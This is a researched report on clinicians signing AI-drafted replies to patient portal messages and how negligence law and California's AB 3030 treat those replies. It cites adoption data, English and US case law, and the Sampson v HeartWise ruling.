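# Clinician sign-off on AI-drafted patient messages and the standard of care

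## How AI-drafted replies work and how negligence law judges a clinician

Patients of most American hospitals can write to their care team through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to the hospital's electronic health record. Since 2023, a growing number of health systems have connected a language model, software that generates text, to the inbox where those messages arrive. The model drafts a reply before any clinician has acted on the message. A clinician then reads the draft and edits it, sends it unchanged, or discards it. In this report, "sign-off" means approving and sending a draft, and a "signed reply" is the message sent to the patient under the clinician's name.

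A wrong reply can injure a patient, for example by telling her to wait a week when she needs emergency care or by overlooking an interaction between a new drug and one she already takes. Those she might hold responsible include the clinician who approved the reply, the clinician's employer (usually a hospital), and the company that sold the software that drafted it. In the United States and England, her claim against the clinician would ordinarily be for negligence. How a court would treat a signed reply depends partly on what the clinician could see and do before sending it.

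### The growth of portal messaging

In 2024, 92% of US hospitals offered secure messaging between patients and providers, according to *Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (2025), a report from ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Patients use secure messaging to ask questions between visits, request refills and follow up on test results.

Researchers at NYU Langone Health measured patient messaging nationally in a study published in *JAMA* in June 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, which pools data from hospitals and clinics that use software from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. Their analysis covered 2,067 hospitals and about 47,100 clinics. Messages per active patient rose 153%, from 0.99 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026). Some reports cite larger figures from the same study, 2.2 and 5.4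 messages a year, but these cover only patients who sent at least one message, according to the medical education outlet ReachMD.

The messages came on top of other care. Office visits rose over the same years from 2.37 to 2.77 per patient, and telephone encounters fell by only 6%. These figures compare only two points in time, so they do not show whether growth in messaging slowed in between, and some earlier research suggests that it was levelling off. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 366 studies published up to September 2025 and concluded that total message volume was still rising but the rate per person had plateaued.

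Payers treat some of this correspondence as medical care. The federal agency that runs Medicare has introduced billing codes for portal messages that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. Much of the other correspondence is unpaid. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) links message volume to work outside regular hours and to clinician burnout, and health systems adopted drafting tools hoping to reduce both.

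### From the patient's message to the signed reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used at the University Medical Center in Groningen, the Netherlands. When a patient sends a message, the software sorts it into one of four categories. It then assembles a prompt, the instructions and data that the model receives, and adds the patient's age, allergies, medications and appointments. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, uses the prompt to draft a reply.

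The information in the prompt limits what the model can draft. At the primary care site in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, a content analysis of drafts, the model had access to the patient's medications but not to clinic notes. If a patient there asked whether to continue the plan from her last visit, the model would have drafted a reply without access to that plan. Hospitals can change what the model receives. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) tested successive versions of the prompt in Colorado, and adding the clinician's most recent assessment and plan made some of the drafts useful. The chart information given to the model therefore differs from hospital to hospital and month to month, and a clinician who does not know what the model received cannot easily tell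 what the draft is missing.

The software drafts a reply automatically, before anyone decides whether the message needs one. The draft appears with the patient's message in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician can start from it or from a blank reply. At a large health system in New York City, the software drafted a reply to every incoming message, and staff never replied to 80% of those messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

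*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study at UC San Diego Health, reproduces real drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. One patient had written about a knee that no longer hurt, new elbow pain, and some test results. The 103-word draft welcomed the news about the knee, suggested that the elbow might need an x-ray or physical therapy, left that decision to an appointment already scheduled, and said no test results were available yet. It ended with a line stating that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that the named clinician had reviewed and edited it. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. In another example, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and rewrote the second with details about the patient.

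Both messages went out as signed replies, as would a draft that a clinician sent unchanged. Sign-off can therefore mean anything from a near-complete rewrite to a single click, and the patient cannot tell from the signature how much work the clinician did.

The person who signs is often not a physician. The Stanford pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) included nurses and eight clinical pharmacists alongside physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In Colorado, 12 nurses and 14 medical assistants took part with 93 physicians and advanced practice providers. Another live trial in the review by Hu and colleagues began with 27 physicians and later added 17 nurses. This mix matters legally because courts compare a professional with others in the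 same profession. A pharmacist and a medical assistant reviewing the same draft about a drug dose have different training, so the hospital's choice of who reviews which messages affects the safety of the system.

### How widely health systems use the tools

Microsoft and Epic announced in April 2023 that they were building OpenAI's models into Epic's record software. UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to deploy drafted replies, according to Microsoft (2023), and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the pilots ran on GPT-4. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages rather than testing the drafts in live care. The live pilots were mainly in Epic's inbox, often using GPT-4 with some local customization.

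By 2024 Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, claimed in a speech that 150 health systems and medical groups were using the software and that it was producing a million drafts a month (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting and bring research insights*). These are the vendor's own figures. The software also drafts replies to messages that nobody answers, so clinicians must have signed fewer replies than that, perhaps far fewer.

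Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, polled executives at 120 US health systems and found that 36% used AI to draft replies in 2026, up 80% in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). That growth implies a share of about 20% in 2025. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians said they used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. The lower figure for physicians is consistent with the figure for health systems, because a system can switch the feature on for only some departments and physicians can ignore it.

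Broader adoption figures are a poor guide to how widely AI-drafted replies are used. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), but that figure covers every AI feature the company sells. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record system in 2024, but that figure also covers more than drafted replies.

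### Written, signed and automated replies

A patient who sends a portal message may now receive a reply that a clinician wrote from scratch, one that an AI system drafted and a clinician signed, or an automated reply, which an AI system wrote and no clinician read before the patient did. The closest widely released product to an automated reply is Ask Emmie, a conversational assistant in Epic's patient portal that answers health questions using the patient's own record. Sutter Health, a California health system, was the first to launch it, in March 2026, and Fierce Healthcare names other organizations that have followed. Ask Emmie does not answer messages addressed to a named doctor, but it can answer questions that patients would otherwise have sent to one. Community Health Network reported 73% fewer billing messages in its staff inboxes after turning it on.

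AI drafting has also spread beyond replies. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, clinicians reviewing laboratory and imaging results can have Epic's software draft a note explaining them to the patient, which the clinicians then review and edit. The patient hasn't asked a question, but the clinician's role is the same as with a signed reply.

The boundary between signed and automated replies will cause trouble. A clinician who checks a draft against the chart and corrects it has reviewed it, while one who presses send without reading has in effect let an automated reply go out under a human name. Much real review will fall between these cases, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Lawmakers have nonetheless begun to attach consequences to the distinction, as in California's law on disclosing AI in patient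 communications.

### What a patient has to prove

Negligence is a claim for compensation for an injury caused by someone else's carelessness. The patient must prove four elements: that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the clinician breached that duty by falling below the standard of care (the level of skill and care the law requires), that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

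Suppose a patient on blood thinners writes that she has had a headache since a fall two days ago. The AI draft recommends rest and a routine appointment, a clinician signs it, and the patient turns out to have bleeding in the brain. Duty is easy to establish, since she was the clinician's patient and the reply was part of her care. For breach, the court would compare the reply with what a competent clinician would have told her, which would very likely have been to seek urgent care. Causation is harder to establish. The claim fails if the damage was already beyond treatment when the reply arrived, or if she would have stayed at home whatever it said, because the careless reply would not have caused her injury. If a scan had come back clear, she would have no injury to claim for, even if the reply was careless.

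None of the four elements of negligence depends on who wrote the first draft of a message. An AI draft can still be relevant to breach, because a court judges the clinician's conduct under the circumstances, which include the draft.

Proving negligence is also a practical obstacle. In English law the patient must show breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, observes that medical claims often fail on proof because clinical decisions are complex and the doctor knows far more about them than the patient does. Berz writes about diagnostic systems and expressly excludes generative models, so her account applies to drafted replies only by analogy. Proof may be somewhat easier for drafted replies, because a portal reply leaves a written text and record systems keep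 audit logs. The New York researchers used such logs to reconstruct how 75 staff members used their drafts, and a lawyer could seek the same logs to find out how a clinician had handled one draft.

### How courts judge breach

Courts in England apply an objective standard. They compare the defendant with a reasonably competent member of the same profession, and they do not lower the standard for a clinician who is inexperienced or doing their honest best. They do take extra knowledge into account, which can count against a defendant who knew more than most. A physician who helped write the hospital's prompt and knows that the model receives no clinic notes might therefore be held responsible for an omission that a colleague could not have suspected.

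In the United States, the standard of care varies by state. Many states rely on custom, meaning what clinicians in the field ordinarily do. Expert witnesses describe the usual practice to the jury, and a clinician who followed it has a strong, sometimes complete, defence. In other states, the test is whether the clinician acted reasonably. Custom counts as evidence, but a jury may conclude that the usual practice was itself careless.

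The two rules could give different results for signed replies. Suppose most family doctors signed drafts after reading only the patient's message and the draft, not the chart. That habit would protect a doctor who shared it in a state that follows custom, but in a state that follows reasonableness, the patient could argue that checking the chart takes a minute or two and would have revealed the blood thinner. About one physician in five was using drafts at the start of 2026, so there is probably no settled way of reviewing them yet, and neither side could say much about custom.

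Berz notes that using custom as the legal test makes fact-finding easier, protects defendants from a judge's own biases and makes outcomes more predictable. But if custom alone fixes the standard of care, a clinician who tries a better method risks liability when something goes wrong, while a colleague who keeps to the outdated method does not.

English courts have tried to keep the advantages and limit the drawbacks through two cases. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and he was severely injured. Medical practice on both precautions varied at the time, and the defendants won. Under the rule from the case, a doctor is not negligent if they acted in line with a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if that is not the majority opinion.

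In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert support protects a doctor only if the expert opinion has a logical and defensible basis. A child had died after a doctor failed to intubate him (place a breathing tube), and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so. The opinion supporting the doctor met the requirement, so the defendant won again. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's leading speech presented the requirement as part of what *Bolam* had already meant by a "responsible" body of opinion. The requirement was decisive in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), which Berz cites. The chance of serious harm was small, but the harm would have been so grave that failing to refer the patient was logically indefensible.

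Both cases rest on what lawyers call the negligence calculus: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how burdensome the precaution is, and how useful the defendant's activity is to society. The appropriate depth of review therefore probably varies from draft to draft. A reply that confirms an appointment time carries little risk, and a quick reading may be enough. The headache after a fall carries a small chance of catastrophe, and opening the chart is an easy precaution. Judges also consider clinical guidelines. A doctor who follows guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence will ordinarily have strong evidence of reasonable practice, while a doctor who departs from an established protocol has to explain why.

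### The fixed test and the changing conduct

Berz points out that people use "standard of care" to mean two different things. It can mean the benchmark, which is the reasonably competent professional with whom the court compares the defendant, or it can mean what that professional would do in a given situation, such as using an AI tool or declining to use it. The benchmark stays the same, but the conduct changes with knowledge, equipment and expectations. Before portals existed, no competent doctor had to watch an inbox for news of a headache, but a doctor who offers portal messaging today needs some arrangement for doing so. A claim that AI has changed the standard of care may therefore be true only in the sense of conduct.

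Other legal rules determine who pays. Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, and product liability makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products. A language model is not an employee, so a hospital's vicarious liability for a harmful signed reply would depend on negligence by the signer or another staff member. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI tools and their willingness to adopt them, a clear liability framework ranked highest on average, and 31% put it first.

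A clinician's review of a draft could matter legally at any of these points. The dispute over signed replies is about whether the review changes the standard of care itself, the conduct that meets the standard, or only who pays when a reply does harm.

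## The view that a signed reply is the clinician's own and the standard of care is unchanged

Many malpractice insurers and lawyers who advise doctors think the standard of care needs no adjustment for AI. They hold that a clinician who approves a draft has advised the patient, and that a court should judge the advice as if the clinician had typed it. American courts have treated clinicians who relied on software in much the same way.

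### Why the origin of the words is irrelevant

Supporters argue that because the test for breach is objective, a court compares the advice with what a competent colleague would have given, whether the doctor took it from an AI draft, a textbook, a colleague's email or memory. In The Hospitalist, Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, compares generative AI to a reference library. He argues that nobody would sue a doctor for looking something up, but that a doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis from generative AI is accountable for it.

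Under this view, liability does not depend only on how carefully the clinician reviewed the draft. A nurse who signs a sound draft without reading it has been careless, but her patient received good advice and has nothing to sue over. A physician who studies a draft for ten minutes and then approves advice that no competent colleague would give has probably breached the standard despite the effort. Wrong advice is not always negligent, however. If another clinic never recorded one of the patient's drugs, a careful clinician could send harmful advice without being negligent, whether they wrote it themselves or signed a draft.

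### An example: calf pain after a long flight

Suppose a 52-year-old woman writes to her family doctor on a Monday. She came home from a twelve-hour flight on Saturday, her left calf is swollen and painful, and she wonders whether she has pulled a muscle. The AI-drafted reply suggests rest, ice, and an appointment if the leg is no better in a week. The doctor has forty messages waiting and sends the draft unchanged after six seconds. On Wednesday a blood clot from the leg reaches her lungs (a pulmonary embolism). She survives with lasting breathlessness.

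Duty is simple. She is the doctor's patient and the doctor answered her question.

On breach, her expert witness would testify that a swollen, painful calf after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, and that a competent family doctor would have arranged for her to be assessed that day. Advice to rest for a week falls short of that standard, whether the doctor typed it or signed an AI draft. Her lawyer would want the jury to hear about the six seconds, which the record system's log might show, but she does not need that evidence to prove breach because the advice would have been inadequate however long the doctor had spent on it.

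The doctor might say that the draft was misleading and that they would have thought of a clot without it. This comes close to admitting that a competent doctor would have thought of one. Saying that they would have typed the same advice anyway does not help either, because the patient's complaint is about the advice, and she does not have to show that the software caused the doctor to give it.

Her claim could fail on causation. If she did not open the reply until Wednesday evening, it cannot have delayed her. As with the headache after a fall, the claim would also fail if the clot had reached her lungs before any reply could help, or if she would have stayed at home anyway, perhaps because she had already refused when her husband urged her to go to hospital. If the experts agreed that treatment begun on Monday would have prevented the embolism in only 30% of such patients, she could not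 show that prompt care would more likely than not have saved her, although some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome. A doctor who had typed the reply could use all of the same defences.

The last element is harm of a kind that the law compensates, and lung damage qualifies.

The example is harder if she mentions only an ache, with no swelling and no flight, but her chart records a clot five years ago. Breach then depends on whether a competent doctor would have opened the chart before answering. Supporters of this view can fairly say that a typed reply raises the same question. But a doctor reading a fluent draft may assume that the model has already taken the chart into account, whereas one who types the reply knows whether they have looked at it.

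### Scribes, trainees and templates

Clinicians already sign much text that they did not write. A medical scribe writes up the consultation while the doctor examines the patient, and the doctor signs the note. In many clinics, the note is now drafted by an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the consultation. In teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in training) draft notes and plans that an attending physician approves. Hospitals also keep stock paragraphs for common questions. If the stock paragraph on leg pain is wrong for a particular patient, the doctor who pastes it into a reply is still responsible, even though a committee wrote it.

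Malpractice insurers already worry about wording that clinicians approve but did not write. *When the Patient Gets the Preview*, from the MPL Association, a trade body for these insurers, describes an oncologist who visited a hospital patient daily and ticked "No fall risk" each time, although she had seen the patient in a wheelchair for years. The patient went home without a fall, but if she had fallen, the oncologist could hardly have defended the entry by saying that the form supplied the words. The association also warns that AI-assisted documentation raises further questions about authorship and verification, and it expects future claim files to include audit trails and patients' messages.

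The comparison with a trainee supports the view less well. When a resident drafts bad advice and an attending approves it, the patient may have a claim against both, and the hospital may be vicariously liable for both if it employs them. When a language model writes the draft, there is no resident to sue. The attending is responsible in either case, which is all this view requires, but a clinician who signs an AI draft may bear a larger share of the blame.

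### One person to hold to account

A signature also gives the patient a named person to ask for an explanation. If it does not satisfy her, she can complain to the clinician's licensing board or sue. She does not need to find out how the model produced the text, a task that would be a serious obstacle in a claim against the developer. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024), a review of 51 rulings on injuries involving software, found that plaintiffs struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect.

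C.K. Wang, chief medical officer at the health data company COTA, says in *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* that the physician is responsible. "In that room, there's only one licensed health care provider," he said, and he considers himself liable for the decisions made there. According to the same article, some health technology companies compare diagnostic software to GPS, where the driver has to stay on the road whatever the directions. The comparison could still be right, but these companies have an interest in it because it puts the liability on their customers, which is a reason to give more weight to people who do not sell the software.

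Insurers have a different interest, because they pay when a doctor loses a case. The Doctors Company is the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, told Medical Economics (*The new malpractice frontier*, 2025) that physicians "bear the biggest risk" when AI contributes to an injury. She also said the company had "no exclusion for AI" and would still defend a physician in such a claim and potentially pay the damages.

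Srivastava told The Hospitalist that malpractice policies did not specify AI coverage and that her company did not ask doctors to list the technology they used. If a clinician the insurer had already vetted stayed involved, she explained, the insurer still faced the kind of risk it had agreed to cover. By that reasoning, a signed reply is ordinary medical advice from an insured doctor.

Srivastava said, however, that some carriers were adding riders (policy amendments) for practices that rely heavily on AI. These often limit coverage to uses approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and exclude experimental features. If the drafting tool lacked FDA approval, a doctor with such a rider could be fully responsible for a signed reply but have no cover for it. Coverage terms show whom insurers expect patients to sue, but they do not bind courts, and insurers can change them at renewal.

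Alex Shahrestani, a lawyer on the State Bar of Texas's AI taskforce, told The Hospitalist that "a doctor should know to validate information given back to them by AI". In another article in The Hospitalist, Kenneth Rashbaum, a cybersecurity lawyer in New York, named over-reliance on AI suggestions as a pressing legal risk. Neither was discussing patient messages in particular, but both warnings apply to a doctor who signs a draft without checking it.

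Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, and her team ran focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. Medical Economics reports that the surgeons generally took the same view, accepting that ultimate responsibility stayed with them even when they used AI, though some wanted to share it if they had followed the AI's instructions properly. Eighteen surgeons are too few to represent the profession, and a surgeon using AI in an operation is in a different position from a nurse with a full inbox.

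Some of the experts who describe the law this way do not like it. Gerke agrees that physicians and hospitals bear liability under current law, but hopes for rules that do not leave physicians bearing it alone. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who wrote the review with Guha, said in *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* that physicians "kind of get left holding the bag". Their comments support the claim that a court today would treat a signed reply as the clinician's own, but they do not support the claim that a court should do so.

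### Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems

The closest case on a physician who relied on software is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. FindLaw reproduces the opinion.

Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville. They had a licence to offer a heart screening program developed by HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. The clinic's staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software. The software used fixed protocols to mark each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before the company sent it back to the clinic.

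Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to the clinic in August 2015. His father had died eight months earlier of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Saylor reviewed the intake examination and read Sampson's electrocardiogram (EKG) as normal. The HeartWise report listed the ultrasound measurements of his heart as within the normal range, and Saylor reviewed those findings too. A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson in September. His mother, who was in the room, said the nurse practitioner recommended that he lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, and otherwise gave him a clean bill of health. Sampson collapsed at home on October 5 and died the same day. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

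Saylor later testified that the clinic's ultrasonographer had taken the measurements and that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. This part of the case most resembles a signed reply, because a physician reviewed a summary and no physician looked at the images, much as a clinician might read a draft without opening the chart.

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise for negligence. She alleged that they had misread the EKG and the ultrasound as normal, missed the disease and failed to refer him to a cardiologist. She also accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud, alleging that the program's advertising promised far more than the program could detect. In September 2022, four days before the trial was due to start, the trial court granted summary judgment to all the defendants, deciding the case in their favor without a trial.

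The supreme court reversed the negligence judgment that the doctors and the clinic had won, but on a procedural ground. The doctors and the clinic had asked for summary judgment only on fraud, so the trial court should not have granted it on negligence too. Dissenting justices would have let the judgment stand because the widow had not first raised that error in the trial court. The court therefore did not decide whether the doctors had been careless, or how closely a doctor must check what software produces. Mello and Guha write that the case could proceed on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized the software's output. This description makes the ruling sound more significant than it was.

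HeartWise won on negligence. Its licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, and the court held that the tasks of interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and deciding on a referral "clearly belonged to Drs. Nixon and Saylor, not to HeartWise". The widow neither alleged nor had evidence that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. Her own cardiology expert said that HeartWise had built the program for people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old. The court also noted that her complaint was about medical care, which Alabama governs by a statute that did not apply to HeartWise.

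The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because a jury could find from the evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because he saw the brochure and sign there only after arriving for his appointment. The case returned to the trial court, and no outcome appears to have been reported.

*Sampson* partly supports the view that a signed reply is the clinician's own, because the court treated medical judgment as the doctors' job even though a company's software had labelled the results. The court relied on a contract that assigned that judgment to the doctors, and a vendor of drafting software could make the same argument if its contract with a hospital contained a similar clause. But the HeartWise software sorted measurements into two categories, and the company compared it to an x-ray that a doctor has to interpret. A draft reply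 to a patient already contains an interpretation, and often a recommendation. The ruling also binds only Alabama courts, and it does not rule out a claim against a developer whose product is badly designed, because the widow never alleged bad design.

### The absence of cases on drafted messages

No lawsuit or ruling over an AI-drafted message that a clinician signed was publicly known by early November 2026. In October 2025, Srivastava said more broadly that no documented US malpractice case had yet made AI central to the claim. There may have been settlements or medical board complaints over such messages, but these are harder to trace because parties often keep settlements confidential and boards do not publish every complaint.

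The lack of cases is weak evidence that signed replies are safe, partly because malpractice litigation is slow. Sampson died in 2015, his widow sued in 2017, and the supreme court ruled in 2023. At that pace, an injury from one of the first AI-drafted replies in 2023 would not reach a state supreme court until about 2031. A patient may also not know that AI drafted the reply, and if a court would treat it as the clinician's own anyway, her lawyer has little reason to find out. Her claim could then be handled as an ordinary malpractice case, with no mention of AI.

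The recent lawsuits over AI medical advice concern chatbots that patients used on their own. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him to limit his movement and stay at home with dizzy spells, and had described a tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism (Reuters, *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition*, 2026). In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle engineer claim that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medication (Guetta, *Don't Tell the Doctor*, ynet, 2026).

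Winters alleges a medical mistake similar to the one in the calf example, but his legal position is very different. Since no clinician gave him the advice, he is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* in Becker's Hospital Review. A company spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". A patient who received the same advice in a signed reply could bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the person who signed it. Richard Anderson, chief executive of The Doctors Company, says in Medical Economics' *An unstable situation* (2026) that the legal system has established ways to sue physicians and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable.

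### The objection that a draft is not like a scribe's note

Critics of the scribe analogy point out that a scribe records what the doctor has already decided, while a drafting model proposes clinical content before the doctor has formed a view. In the calf example, the model supplied the diagnosis (a strain), the treatment (rest) and the level of urgency (a week), and the doctor only approved them.

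Researchers at Dartmouth collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large academic hospital and compared the clinicians' replies with those of several language models. TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden* reports that models not adapted to the task wrote more medical assessment and treatment planning than the clinicians did. Their replies tended to be longer but rarely included follow-up questions. For the woman with the sore calf, a follow-up question might have been the most useful part of the reply. Adapted models asked more questions, so the objection is weaker for a hospital that has tuned its system well.

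The trainee is a better comparison than the scribe because a trainee proposes clinical content. But an attending can ask a resident why she thinks the leg is only strained, and her answer may reveal that she never considered a clot. A clinician reviewing an AI draft has only the text. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, write that liability is harder to assign when neither clinicians nor manufacturers can explain an AI system's recommendations. A resident also has a reason to be careful that a language model lacks, because a hospital or licensing board can discipline her.

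Defenders can answer that these differences affect how carefully a clinician should check, not who is responsible for the result. Doctors can't question a textbook or a stock paragraph either, and they remain responsible for how they use both. If a draft comes with no reasons, a competent clinician should rely on it less. And a clinician does not need to know how the model works to see that "swollen calf" and "long flight" in a patient's message call for an urgent assessment.

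This answer is convincing on breach in cases like the calf example, where anyone who reads the message carefully can see the danger. It is less convincing when the danger is in the chart, or when the draft is plausible enough that competent reviewers often miss the error. Researchers have tested that possibility by planting errors in drafts, as in the simulation summarized in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Even on this view, clinicians may have to check drafts in ways they would never need to check their own typing, so the benchmark would still be the competent clinician but would require different conduct.

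The answer also leaves out the signer's lack of control. An attending who stops trusting a resident can supervise her more closely or ask the hospital to remove her from the clinic. A nurse who stops trusting the drafts can ignore them and write her own replies, but she usually cannot change the model, the prompt or the number of messages waiting for her.

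## The view that clinician review sets a reply apart from an automated one

Under California law, a clinic may send an AI-written message about a patient's health like any other letter if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. Otherwise, the clinic must tell the patient that AI wrote the message and how to reach a person. This approach differs from that of the insurers and lawyers who see a signed reply as ordinary medical advice.

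People on both sides hold clinicians responsible for advice they have checked and sent, so they agree about most signed replies. They disagree about a draft that a clinician signs without reading. People who regard every signed reply as the clinician's own would say that the signature makes the warning used for automated replies unnecessary. If review is what counts, the patient should have received that warning.

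### What AB 3030 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 1, 2025, is the clearest expression of this view. It applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about "patient clinical information", which means information relating to a patient's health status. The law excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. It covers a reply about a swollen calf, and presumably also a message that moves an appointment earlier because a blood test came back abnormal.

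A covered message needs a disclaimer stating that generative AI produced it. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter, email or similar one-off message, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The message also needs clear instructions for contacting a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person, so the contact does not have to be a clinician. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out that these duties apply to every covered message, even if the patient has received AI-generated messages before.

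Neither duty applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has "read and reviewed" the message. A health system that drafts replies with AI and has nurses and doctors sign them is therefore exempt from both duties, provided that the signers actually read the drafts.

State regulators enforce AB 3030 through powers they already had. The state oversees health facilities and clinics under their licensing laws, and one of California's two medical boards oversees each physician. The act lists no specific penalties, according to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024). According to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, facilities and clinics risk fines and action against their licenses, and physicians risk discipline. The act gives patients no express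 right to sue over a missing disclaimer.

### How the exemption entered the bill

An earlier version of the bill treated reviewed messages differently. *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, an April 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft that required a label on every AI-generated message. If a clinician had reviewed a written message, the label had to state that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. The committee wanted patients to bring "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to what they read. It gave the example of an AI assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol.

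According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis*, amendments to the bill on June 27, 2024 replaced the required label for reviewed messages with the exemption and limited the bill to clinical information. The board supported the bill. Six weeks later, Farouk and Soares (2024) wrote *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter for the state's hospital and medical associations. They declared both groups neutral and thanked the bill's author for the latest amendment. They also accepted that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI".

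A signed reply fits both halves of that phrase because AI generated it and it also came from the provider who approved it. The exemption resolves the ambiguity by giving priority to the review. *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* (Metnick, Spinelli and Watson, 2024) reports that medical associations backed the exemption because they feared that clinicians would otherwise give up tools that save them time.

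The exemption also has a better justification than convenience. No professional has checked an unreviewed message for the model's mistakes, so the patient needs to know to do some checking herself. When a nurse has compared the message with what the patient wrote, that checking has already been done, and a licensing board can hold the nurse accountable for it. This argument depends on the quality of the review, which the statute does little to ensure.

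### What "read and reviewed" leaves open

AB 3030 does not define "read" or "reviewed". It sets no minimum review time and does not state whether the reviewer must open the patient's chart, compare the draft with the patient's question, or keep a record of doing so.

The word "read" excludes the most extreme cases from the exemption. The knee and elbow draft that researchers reproduced from UC San Diego was 103 words long, which would take roughly 26 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. The doctor in the calf-pain example signed after six seconds, long enough to read about 24 words. If that draft was anywhere near 103 words, the doctor cannot have read it all, and a regulator with access to the audit log could probably show that the exemption did not apply.

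"Reviewed" is harder to define. Courts generally assume that each word in a statute adds something, which suggests that the clinician must read the whole message and also consider whether it is right for this patient. A hospital could reply that any attentive reading involves some consideration. The disagreement would matter most when the danger, such as an earlier clot, appears only in the patient's chart.

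Under AB 3030, the reviewer can be anyone licensed or certified under the part of California's code that governs the health professions, which includes physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists and optometrists. AB 3030 doesn't require the reviewer to know the patient or work in the relevant field, although other laws on scope of practice still apply. Medical assistants generally hold no state license in California, so their review would not count. A clinic where medical assistants used the drafts, as some did in the Colorado trial, would need to add the disclaimer or have someone else read the messages.

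The exemption also has no express rule about when the review must happen. Morgan Lewis reads it as requiring review before the message is sent. That is surely the sensible reading, because later review cannot help a patient who has already followed mistaken advice.

### An exemption from disclosure only

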